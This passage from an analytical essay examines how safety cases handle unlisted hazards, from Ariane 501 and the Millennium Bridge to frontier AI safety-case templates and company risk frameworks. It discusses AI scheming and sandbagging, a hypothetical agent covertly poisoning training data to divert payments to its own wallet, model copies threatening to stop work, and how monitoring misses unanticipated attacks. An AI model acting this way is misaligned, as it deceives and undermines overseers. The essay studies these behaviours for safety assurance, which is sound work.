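The rocket also had a second unit that was supposed to take over if the first failed, whatever the cause. Both units ran the same software and would make the same mistake, so this safeguard protected only against random hardware faults. Lions suggests that the units could have kept supplying their best estimate of the rocket's position instead of shutting down. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA undertook to stop such shutdowns, correct the original error and test the units with real trajectories. Stopping the shutdowns is the most relevant of these changes to novel hazards, because it should also limit the damage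 from software errors that nobody has found yet.

### The Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. It swayed sideways so much under the crowds that it closed two days later, and it did not reopen until 2002, after engineers had fitted dampers to absorb the motion. Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, investigated the cause, and Dallard and colleagues described the results in *The London Millennium Footbridge* (2001).

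People push slightly sideways with every step. If the deck is moving, they adjust their balance in ways that tend to push it further in the direction it is already going. Arup found that each walker's sideways force was roughly proportional to the deck's sideways speed. A damper's force is also proportional to speed but opposes the motion, so the walkers were cancelling out the bridge's natural damping.

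If people are spread evenly along a span, the swaying starts to grow once their number exceeds

N = 8πζfM / k,

where ζ is the damping ratio (a measure of how quickly the swaying dies away), f is the frequency of the sway, M is the mass that effectively takes part in it, and k is the force per walker for each unit of speed, about 300 newton-seconds per metre in Arup's tests. Take an imaginary span with a damping ratio of 0.7%, a frequency of 1 hertz and an effective mass of 100,000 kg. The threshold is 8π × 0.007 × 1 × 100,000 / 300, or about 59 people.

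The span hardly moves below the threshold, so a trial with 40 volunteers would have been reassuring even though 80 would have caused alarming movement. Small-scale testing can therefore completely miss a hazard that depends on how many people use the system at once.

The British design code covered vertical vibration from pedestrians but not this sideways effect. Fujino and colleagues had already described the effect in a 1993 study of a crowded Japanese footbridge, where some pedestrians had fallen into step with the sideways motion. Arup later found older examples, including a road bridge in Auckland that swayed under a march in 1975. The Millennium Bridge therefore belongs in the middle grade, a known hazard that the designers' list omitted. But Arup's formula for the threshold was new, so an engineer who had read the earlier work would have known about the hazard but not how many people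 it would take to cause it.

A pattern based on the design code would have had the same gap as the code. A bespoke argument might have done better, since the bridge was unusually slender and its designers had good reason to ask how it differed from others. But they had carefully worked out an original design and still missed the effect. A wider literature search could have found the 1993 study, although it appeared in an earthquake engineering journal, where a footbridge designer might not think to look. It is much less certain than for Ariane that a better search would have changed the outcome.

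In all three failures, someone had already described the hazard. The Nimrod's crews, the people who planned Ariane 5's trajectory, and a few researchers on vibration had the knowledge that the engineers lacked. The engineers needed to consult those people, and neither a pattern nor a bespoke argument makes that happen unless it requires its author to ask. Three hand-picked cases can't show that undescribed hazards are rare, though, and hindsight makes nearly any hazard look better known than it was.

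### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer who developed STPA, is the best-known critic of safety cases and thinks the method itself is the problem. Whoever writes a safety case starts with the claim that the system is safe and has to support it, which invites confirmation bias. Reviewers then see a one-sided selection of evidence and may find it convincing. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* reports that she also complains that companies often write the safety case after the design is finished. An unwelcome finding would be expensive at that stage, which makes the bias worse. She wants certification to concentrate on trying to show that the system is unsafe.

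The Nimrod fits this description well, but it doesn't prove that the method was to blame. The belief that the aircraft was safe came from 30 years of flying and predated the safety case, so a team that had compiled only a hazard log would probably have believed it too. Haddon-Cave shares part of Leveson's concern and warns that GSN can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the diagram starts with the conclusion. But he also calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended keeping them, renaming them "risk cases" and giving operators and maintainers a major role in writing them.

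Habli and colleagues, who support safety cases, concede that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. They reject some other objections as resting on false premises, such as the claim that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. They also point out that few safety methods have good evidence behind them, so it is more useful to ask whether and when safety cases do better than the alternatives. This reply is reasonable, but it applies equally to Leveson's preferred methods and does not settle which methods work better.

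The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group accepts that the charge of bias "may very well be justified" and compares a typical safety case to a trial in which only one side speaks. But it worries that Leveson's remedy would replace a positive bias with a negative one, and it proposes that a safety case set out both the safe and unsafe characteristics of a system. On this view, a safety case that shows a system is not yet safe has succeeded, because people need to know this. Companies may find this hard to accept when a contract or launch date depends on the result.

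The most detailed reply is the method in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* by Richard Hawkins of York. Authors write one level of the argument, look for significant challenges to it, decide how to respond, and make the changes before starting the next level. They can rebut a challenge, change the system or the argument, add an argument for confidence in a particular item, make a claim about how people will operate the system, or require monitoring. People who did not write the safety case then review it, and the developer keeps it up to date while the system is in use.

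Hawkins and colleagues use the example of an insulin pump whose hazard log has three entries: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. One challenge is that the log may be incomplete, and another is that it omits allergic reactions, which earlier pumps caused. In response, they add allergic reactions to the log and to a new branch of the argument. They also argue that the search for hazards was rigorous and set up a way for users to report new ones.

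This is a clear improvement on assuming the log is complete. But the allergic reactions are evidence that the search was not rigorous enough, and in the example, the authors don't search again. They argue for confidence in the log by citing a well-defined process, qualified people and a thorough review, all of which could have been in place when the search missed the allergy. A sceptical reviewer should ask what else it missed. Hawkins does allow for stronger measures once a system is in use. Engineers may need to restrict the system or even stop using it while they assess a new challenge.

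Hawkins illustrates the method only on this simplified pump and leaves tests on complex systems and tests by independent developers to future work. The best practical support for the idea is still BlackBerry QNX's success when it asked its engineers to argue that its product was unsafe. Hawkins fixes the steps of the process but lets the people writing the argument choose its structure, so they can use the method with or without a pattern.

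### Faults that recur in real safety arguments

Bias affects which evidence an author chooses, but even an author with all the evidence can reason badly from it. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three real safety arguments, two about European air traffic and one about a site for nuclear waste in Switzerland. They combined the fallacies they found with those from general lists and sorted them into eight groups, including circular reasoning, mathematical fallacies, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence.

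Several of these fallacies can lead engineers to overlook a hazard. An engineer who argues from ignorance treats the lack of evidence for a hazard as evidence that there is none. One who relies on an unrepresentative sample draws conclusions from conditions that differ from those in use, as happened with Ariane. Three arguments are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and an argument that contains a fallacy fails to show that a system is safe but doesn't show that it is dangerous.

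Driverless vehicles are closer to general-purpose AI because they also rely on machine learning and meet situations that nobody has listed. Kane, Black and Koopman (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, describe common ways of arguing that such vehicles are safe: conformance to a safety standard not written for autonomy, a good record in earlier use ("proven in use"), field testing, simulation and formal verification (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification). They had seen both credible and faulty arguments, and had found certain faults in numerous safety cases.

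Each of these approaches can support a sound argument, but each has a weakness when the hazard is new. A standard written for human drivers may leave out hazards a driver would have handled. A simulator contains only the situations its programmers put into it, and a proof covers only what is in the specification. "Proven in use" reasoning failed for both the Nimrod and Ariane.

Field testing can reveal hazards that nobody thought of, but finding rare ones takes an enormous amount of testing. Suppose a company wants to show that its vehicles have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate of one per 100 million miles, the chance of seeing none in m hundred million miles is e⁻ᵐ. This falls to 5% when m is about 3, so the company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. If it changes the software significantly, it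 can't simply count the earlier miles towards the new version.

Kane and colleagues call some of the recurring faults "anti-patterns" and hope that designers and auditors will use them to detect mistakes. A reviewer can check any argument, even a bespoke one, against a list of anti-patterns, so fixed structures may be more useful for criticising safety arguments than for writing them. But the list contains only mistakes someone has already noticed, so a reviewer who finds none of them has learned very little about whether a hazard is missing.

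## Safety case templates and sketches for frontier AI

Researchers began publishing detailed designs for frontier AI safety cases in 2024. They did not write them to justify a real release, so there is no operating record to judge them by. Readers can still check what each design would require a developer to list and how a gap in that list would affect the argument.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early framework in March 2024. Buhl and colleagues followed in October. Two more detailed designs appeared in November, one about cyberattacks and the other about AI systems that hide their goals. Feakins and colleagues list some other work, including Anthropic's sketches of parts of a safety case, a sketch about keeping an AI agent under control, and an example about safeguards against misuse. *Constructing Safety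 Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposed reusable templates.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds, and explain them with a robber who might steal a diamond:

- Inability: The robber is an infant. The model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- Control: The robber is in jail. The model might cause a catastrophe if it were free to act, but monitoring and other restrictions prevent it.
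- Trustworthiness: The robber does not steal. The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: The head of the security firm says the diamond is secure. A credible AI adviser judges the model safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. Inability arguments are the most practical today, but a model that could do half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

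In principle, an inability argument is also the best protection against a hazard that nobody has described, because a sufficiently weak model can't cause a catastrophe by any route, including one its developers never considered. This reasoning works for GPT-2, an early language model that Clymer and colleagues consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe. With a stronger model, developers can only show that it fails at particular tasks that someone has chosen.

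Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams will inevitably miss some ways of causing harm. They ask only that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with malicious users, and with the model itself, at finding them. This standard is more realistic than requiring a complete list, but it is still hard to meet when a small team has a few weeks and the model may have millions of users.

To build a whole safety case, a developer would describe the system and the planned release, list the unacceptable outcomes, and justify any assumptions about the setting. It would then divide the system into small groups of AI models, people and other software, and assess each group. The last step is to look for harm that arises only when groups interact. For example, many copies of a model might attack at once and leave the developer no time to respond, or copies that run hospitals or power grids might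 threaten to stop work. Clymer and colleagues say their examples are not comprehensive, but the step is a useful prompt, much like the branch on interactions in Kelly and McDermid's functional pattern.

They also show how a fast response could limit harm. Suppose the developer withdraws all its models as soon as it catches one trying to cause a catastrophe. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, the developer catches it with probability c, and otherwise it fails unnoticed. If the attempts are independent and continue until one of them succeeds or the developer catches one, the chance that success comes first is

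s / (s + c).

With invented values of 2% for s and 78% for c, the result is 0.02 / 0.80, or 2.5%. For an unanticipated method, c is likely to be much lower, because nobody designed the monitoring to detect it. If c fell to 8%, the result would be 20%. Clymer and colleagues add that the attempts are not really independent, since a model that fails unnoticed may learn something about the controls.

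Buhl and colleagues illustrate their four components with a short example. The objective is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model stays below certain levels of dangerous capability, and the evidence includes test results and a record of how experts chose those levels. No practical test could confirm this figure directly, so its reliability depends on the choice of capabilities. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario one by one, and suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for specific applications rather than for general release.

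### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out a full inability argument about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They use CAE and state an argument's assumptions in a "side-claim" next to it.

The template's top-level claim is that the AI system is safe enough overall. A complete safety case would divide this claim into domains such as cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the template develops only the cyber branch. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on risk because they think a number would make the case look more rigorous than current methods allow.

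They then divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer writes a set of risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks, who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model can't make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

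The developer can't test this on a real power grid, so its proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a person or a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. If results on these exercises are a good indicator of performance in real attacks, and the model does not raise the analyst's performance to the apprentice's level, the developer can conclude that this risk model is of no concern.

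Finally, the developer chooses how to run the tests. People might use the model as an assistant, or it might work as an agent, with or without human help. The testers also have to get the model's best possible performance, using better prompts, extra tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). They must also rule out "sandbagging", where the model deliberately underperforms.

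The argument depends on a list at almost every level.

| What somebody lists | What the side-claim says | Support for the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | The list covers every major domain, and the combined risk is acceptable | Outside assessments, or methods such as STPA and FMEA |
| Types of cyberattack | Conventional and novel attacks cover everything | None, because it is meant to be true by definition |
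| Risk models | The selection is justified | Work by recognised experts, or outside review |
| Proxy tasks and score thresholds | They are adequate for the risk model | Experiments and expert opinion |
| Aspects of the tasks to check | Nothing relevant is missing | None |
| Ways of running the tests | They address the risk model adequately | Expert opinion |
| Reasons a test might understate ability | Poor technique and sandbagging are the only key ones | None |

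The side-claim about types of attack has a gap. The template's glossary defines a conventional attack as one that uses well-understood, currently observed techniques, and a novel attack as one that uses speculative AI capabilities for currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has used fits neither definition. Defining "novel" as "not conventional" would fix this, but the gap shows how easily a known hazard can fit none of the categories in a set that seems to cover everything.

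Goemans and colleagues depend less on the list of risk models by testing the easiest ones. They reason that a model that can't help with an unsophisticated attack is unlikely to be dangerous in a more demanding one. This would cover many attacks that nobody listed. But it assumes that tasks easy for people are also easy for models, and a model might fail at a beginner's exercise yet do well at a harder one that draws on broad knowledge.

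Goemans and colleagues also note that their claims are all-or-nothing, and suggest attaching probabilities to them in future. Excluding the side-claim that is meant to be true by definition, six lists could be inadequate. A reviewer who was 95% confident in each, and whose judgements were independent, would be only 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% confident in all six. Goemans and colleagues describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

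The branch on novel attacks rests on three pieces of evidence rather than a list of attacks: the developer monitors the model's use and the wider threat landscape, it will revise the safety case if it discovers a new kind of attack, and it can quickly take the model offline. Anyone who follows the template therefore has to plan for attacks that nobody has described, which the older patterns rarely require.

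Feakins and colleagues criticise this branch for placing evidence directly under a claim. The criticism matters because an argument that relies on monitoring has to show that the developer would detect new attacks in time and then act. Goemans and colleagues themselves record defeaters for both points. Harm might come too quickly, especially if anyone can download the model, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. They leave these defeaters for the writer of a full safety case to answer. Until someone does, the evidence supports the claim that the developer would probably notice and try to respond, which is weaker than the claim that the risk is acceptable.

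### Whether the strongest models still qualify

AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* announced the template as usable for "some current AI systems". It very probably no longer works for the strongest models, because the threshold in its main example is low. The developer must show that the model can't raise a data analyst to the level of someone in the first few years of a security career.

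Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, expected that by early 2026 leading developers would have agents that could do tasks that take a research engineer six to eight hours. An agent that skilled at programming would almost certainly help the analyst pass the threshold. A developer could still use the argument for a small model, or for a risk model in which the attacker is much more expert.

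Clymer and colleagues rated capability tests as strong evidence but found that they scale poorly to more powerful systems, and Buhl and colleagues did not expect inability to remain the main argument in the long run. When the inability argument fails, a developer has to rely on control, trustworthiness or deference. The developer also loses the protection that a weak model offers against hazards missing from the list.

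### A sketch that starts from one suspected behaviour

Goemans and colleagues start from a type of harm, whereas Balesni and colleagues start from a type of behaviour. They define scheming as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They write the chance that scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome as a product:

P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes).

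A developer can argue that the first factor is low because the model can't reason in the necessary way. It can argue that the third is low because the model is too weak to do serious harm, or because control measures would stop it. Balesni and colleagues think arguments about the second factor, which concern whether the model has harmful goals, are too undeveloped to be the main support for a safety case.

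The first factor is the most useful for novel hazards. If a model can't scheme, it won't cause harm through scheming, even harm that nobody listed. The third factor offers less protection, because testers can estimate it only for harms they have thought of. Balesni and colleagues assume that the developer has identified every relevant capability, and say there is no agreed procedure for ensuring this.

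Even a perfect argument about the first factor would not cover harm that involves no scheming. For example, someone might fine-tune a model to insert vulnerabilities into important software, even if the model could never have devised the plan itself.

Balesni and colleagues apply their arguments to a hypothetical agent that prepares training data inside an AI company. The danger is that the agent secretly alters the data. A model trained on that data to process a partner company's invoices would then send some payments to a cryptocurrency wallet the agent controls.

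Balesni and colleagues made up the results in this example to show how the argument would work. The agent does well on most tests of visible scheming, and people won't always be watching its reasoning, so the developer can't argue that it is unable to scheme. The agent also succeeds about half the time when testers instruct it to carry out the attack in a simulation, so the developer can't argue that it is unable to do harm. After several rounds of improvement to the monitoring and human review, the estimated chance of a successful attack falls to about 0.75%, which the imaginary judge accepts.

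The 0.75% estimate covers only data poisoning, though the controls might well stop some other harmful acts too. The top claim is that deploying the agent poses no unacceptable risk during its one-year lifetime. The argument for this claim assumes that the overall risk is acceptable if none of the identified risks is unacceptable. That step reintroduces the completeness gap, and it also assumes that risks which are acceptable separately remain acceptable together.

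### Detail or reuse

AISI helped to start this work. In 2024 it announced that it would write sketches, collaborate with AI companies and research groups, and look for flaws in the results. It preferred sketches because detail makes gaps easier to find.

AISI's example is a red team that tries to break the controls on a model. Anyone writing a sketch has to specify where the model runs, which controls are in place, and whether the red team may keep refining its attacks. A critic can then object that real attackers would get more attempts. AISI also pointed out that a red team's failure to find a problem is good evidence only if there is reason to think the team was capable and motivated.

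The data-poisoning example supports AISI's reasoning. Balesni and colleagues specify that their agent can read the company's internal code and use its communication channels, so a reader can immediately ask what else the agent might do there, such as persuading a colleague to give it more access. A template with a placeholder for {deployment context} would not suggest that question until somebody filled it in.

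But very little of the detail transfers, as AISI expected. The figures of 50% and 0.75% don't apply to a model that answers customers' questions, whose developer would have to identify new threats, design new tests and probably add new controls. The headings of the cyber template would transfer to another model with little change, and so would any gap in them.

AISI never presented the sketches as finished arguments. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that researchers can't yet write "full and correct" safety cases for frontier AI. Open questions include how to word the top claim and how far arguments and test results generalise.

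### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues think this research uses the term "safety case" but adopts too little of the method. They mainly object that AI researchers concentrate on whether to release a finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly, they argue, because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during tests. An AI safety case should likewise cover early choices, such as what to remove from the training data, and should continue until the developer retires the model.

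This is fair to Clymer and colleagues and to Goemans and colleagues, who both say that they focus on deployment decisions. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who tell developers to start the safety case during development, track warning signs after release, and update the argument after events such as a new jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this passage but consider it brief.

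The complaint matters for novel hazards because a developer who starts searching after training has had fewer chances to find one and has fewer ways to remove it. For instance, the developer can no longer filter the training data without retraining the model.

Feakins and colleagues also question which hazards count. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, with damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes hazardous only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides. A severity threshold is particularly hard to apply to novel hazards, because nobody knows how severe a hazard is until someone has studied it. A developer could exclude a hazard because it seems minor and never look at it again.

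Clymer and colleagues also proposed turning AI safety arguments into fixed standards. As an example, they give a short argument for a rule that Anthropic had adopted. Its conclusion is that AI systems are likely to be safe if they can't replicate on their own, or if the developer secures the models against theft and monitors what they do. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases need to change over time. The example supports their objection, because a model that can't copy itself might still help someone make a weapon, and a regulator applying only this rule would approve it. However, Clymer and colleagues propose fixed standards only where they are appropriate, and they also want auditors to keep checking safety cases and revoke approval if new evidence undermines them.

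### Their own example

Feakins and colleagues present their own argument in GSN. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The level below addresses two hazardous events, CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment (in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals). For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for every stage.

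The example addresses the neglect of development, but it has the same completeness gap. Feakins and colleagues describe these as "two of many" possible hazardous events, so the two branches can't establish the top goal. A criminal's use of a model to attack a power grid would fit under neither branch, although Goemans and colleagues' entire template is about that hazard.

They meant this as a case study, not a finished safety case, and they say that hazard identification should continue throughout a system's life. But an engineer who reused the structure would reproduce the gap. The engineer could close it by limiting the top goal to the two events, or by adding a goal that the developer has searched for other events and will keep searching. Specialists repeated this familiar weakness while criticising other people's safety cases, which suggests that it is very easy to overlook.

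Their account of risk reduction is more helpful with novel hazards. They trace CBRN capability to information in the training data, which is too large for developers to clean completely. Developers can reduce the risk by training the model on people's ratings of its answers and, because this is imperfect, by also training it to reason about safety rules before it replies. After each measure, developers ask what risk remains. In the example, somebody has to decide whether to accept more sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as a side effect of training on ratings. A developer who works this way has a good chance of noticing a hazard that a safety measure creates, as the Wildcat team did when it realised that a stopped vehicle could fall into enemy hands.

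### Do safety cases make developers reason worse?

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that AI companies should be open about risk mainly by publishing risk reports rather than safety cases. A risk report compiles the evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk at a company and discusses the biggest problems with how the company is handling it.

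Greenblatt expects that emphasising safety cases would mainly lead to bad ones, and would make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. He also doubts that exposing a poor safety case would provoke strong action. He still thinks companies should say when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety, and should plausibly try to write a safety case for others to criticise within the risk report.

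Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence of risk throughout development. On their reading, Greenblatt is objecting to what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision. They describe well how people should write safety cases, but Greenblatt is predicting how companies will write them. The Nimrod inquiry found that experienced organisations had produced the kind of document he fears, and AI companies also face commercial pressure to release their models. The reply therefore shows that safety cases can be written without harming reasoning, but it gives little reason to expect that companies will write them that way.

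Another advantage of risk reports is that omitting a serious hazard makes them incomplete but not necessarily false, whereas the same omission may lead a safety case to a false conclusion. But whoever decides whether to release the model still needs to know whether the report covers everything important. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of Anthropic's first risk report, calls for a section on risks that the company did not consider.

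As a compromise, Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, which reviewers would read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that using both would fail. BlackBerry QNX benefited from asking its own engineers to argue against its product, so it seems worth giving outsiders the same task. They would probably be most useful for hazards that the developer has left out but people elsewhere know about.

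### Which novel hazards each design could register

All of these designs depend on people to search for novel hazards. They differ in whether, once someone had noticed a hazard, the developer would have a place for it in the safety case or a reason to reconsider the conclusion.

| Design | Known hazard by a new route | Known hazard left off the list | Hazard nobody has described |
|---|---|---|---|
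| Clymer and colleagues | Yes, through red teams and the step on interactions | Yes, if outsiders write a risk case | Only if auditors notice it and revoke approval |
| Buhl and colleagues | Yes, through updates after release | Yes, if reviewers spot it | Only if a warning sign leads to an update |
| Goemans and colleagues | Yes, as another cyber risk model | Yes, for cyberattacks | Yes, for cyberattacks that monitoring detects |
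| Balesni and colleagues | Yes, if it involves scheming | Yes, as another threat | No separate place, though limits on scheming might contain it |
| Feakins and colleagues' example | Yes, for the two listed events | Only by adding a branch | No place |

The cyber template handles hazards that nobody has described best, but only within its own domain. If people became emotionally dependent on a chatbot, the monitoring for new cyberattacks would not cover it. That hazard would enter the safety case only if somebody questioned the list of risk domains at the top, which Goemans and colleagues leave out of scope.

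The scheming sketch is better at exposing new routes to harm because it describes one agent's access and tasks in detail, as one would expect from a bespoke argument. The template's advantage comes from a branch that a sketch could also include.

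## How AI developers and regulators treat hazards outside the standard categories

The cyber inability template leaves the list of risk domains at its top for others to complete. In practice, each AI company writes that list itself, in a published safety framework that sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do as models become able to cause them. A hazard missing from the framework is unlikely to get a branch in any safety case the company writes.

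### What the frameworks list

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each name a few categories of severe risk.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Categories | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel types; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine learning research together with misalignment |
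| Who changes them | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | Internal bodies, with few public details |
| Provision for other risks | Each risk report states how the company chose its threats | A second tier of categories for risks that need more research | "Systematic risk identification" as part of risk assessment |

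Anthropic treats the four categories as a minimum. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report must give the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. These criteria help to sort known risks, but the policy doesn't require anyone to search for unknown ones. The nearest thing to such a requirement is a plan for when AI can do most of the company's research. Anthropic intends to log all critical development work and have AI examine the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles. It also wants its own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes, which pay people to report flaws. That comparison would fairly test how well the red team searches, but only for new routes to harms already on the list.

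OpenAI sets a stricter test for new categories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability qualifies only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A new hazard is hard to measure because nobody will have built a test for it yet. OpenAI therefore has a second tier, called Research Categories, for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't meet all the criteria. Once someone has noticed a hazard, OpenAI can place it there even if it is only partly understood. OpenAI named five such categories in April 2025: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

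In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI went further and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had identified. The current version relies on a more general assessment of risks, informed by internal research and outside experts.

Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments include a systematic search for risks, and says on its website that it will develop its safety framework as it identifies new ones. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement. Readers therefore have little basis for deciding how good the search is.

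Listing a hazard doesn't guarantee that a developer has planned a response to it, either. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached "critical", the highest level in its cybersecurity category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted when the framework came out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to that level.

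### How categories come and go

The treatment of persuasion shows how much the choice of categories depends on a company's judgement. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework but removed it in April 2025, saying it would instead handle the risk through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Five months later, although the hazard had probably changed little, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

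The companies have also moved in different directions on weapons. Google DeepMind (2024) started with biosecurity and now covers all four CBRN types. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to its second tier. Anthropic had a CBRN threshold in 2025, but its current thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons. Each choice may be reasonable, since a language model probably helps less with a nuclear programme, which needs scarce material, than with a biological one. But each of the three lists omits hazards that the others include.

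Anthropic keeps the most detailed public record of changes to its policy. In October 2024, it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and reduced its threshold for autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" that prompts further tests. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks", and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025, it promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The current policy doesn't repeat that promise, although the regular risk reports are an obvious occasion to reconsider the list.

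Anthropic recently made two changes that narrowed or clarified existing categories. In May 2026, it redefined its threshold for novel weapons around AI that can replace scarce human experts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this as the main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes. In July, Anthropic clarified that automated research would cross its threshold only if overall AI progress sped up dramatically or if models could replace its entire research staff. The threshold would not apply if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic admits that this threshold has been difficult to apply.

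Mowshowitz no longer takes such documents literally. He expects a company to rewrite a threshold if an apparently harmless model crosses it, and to act if an obviously dangerous model stays below it. A company that can change its list of hazards this easily can quickly add a new one, or remove one when a launch is due.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy specified a list of controls for each future level of capability. Anthropic now finds such lists "overly rigid" and prefers to describe what a developer should have to argue, leaving open how to argue it. This experience is evidence in favour of bespoke arguments, though the change also gives Anthropic more freedom. The policy's four categories are still fixed in advance.

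### What the EU and California require

Regulators' lists of hazards are partly based on the companies' own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, names company frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the EU. When a regulator and a developer list the same categories, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

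The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the Code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and requires their providers to always assess four "systemic" risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

Providers must also look for other systemic risks, which are large-scale risks arising from a model's most advanced capabilities. They first list possible dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In doing so, they must consider information about their own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the EU's AI Office. They then decide which of these dangers are systemic and write scenarios for how those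 could happen. Their tests must include open-ended exploration that might reveal unexpected behaviour.

This is closer to a required hazard search than anything in Anthropic's policy. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, which did not fit the cyber template, could be considered here as a danger to public health. But the provider carries out the search and decides which of the hazards it finds are systemic, so a company that wants a short list can probably find a reason to reject most of them.

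California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, has a closed definition instead. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon.
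- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer has to publish how it assesses these risks, but the definition doesn't require it to look for other kinds. A hazard that harmed a million people slightly, or built up over several years, would fall outside the definition. The advantage of a closed list is that a court can more easily tell whether a company ignored a listed risk, such as cyberattacks, than whether it searched thoroughly enough for unlisted ones.

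Companies have responded with separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and the Californian law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk in a separate compliance framework. This keeps each document shorter, but the people who write the main safety argument may never hear about a hazard found in the search done for the EU.

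### Anthropic's risk report as a bespoke argument

Anthropic's earlier safety arguments relied heavily on showing that a model had not reached a dangerous level of ability. In February, the company admitted that this was becoming harder to show with confidence for the ability to do AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its stronger models.

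Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most developed example of what followed. The 186-page report covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its argument about misalignment, the most formal of the three, concerns Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

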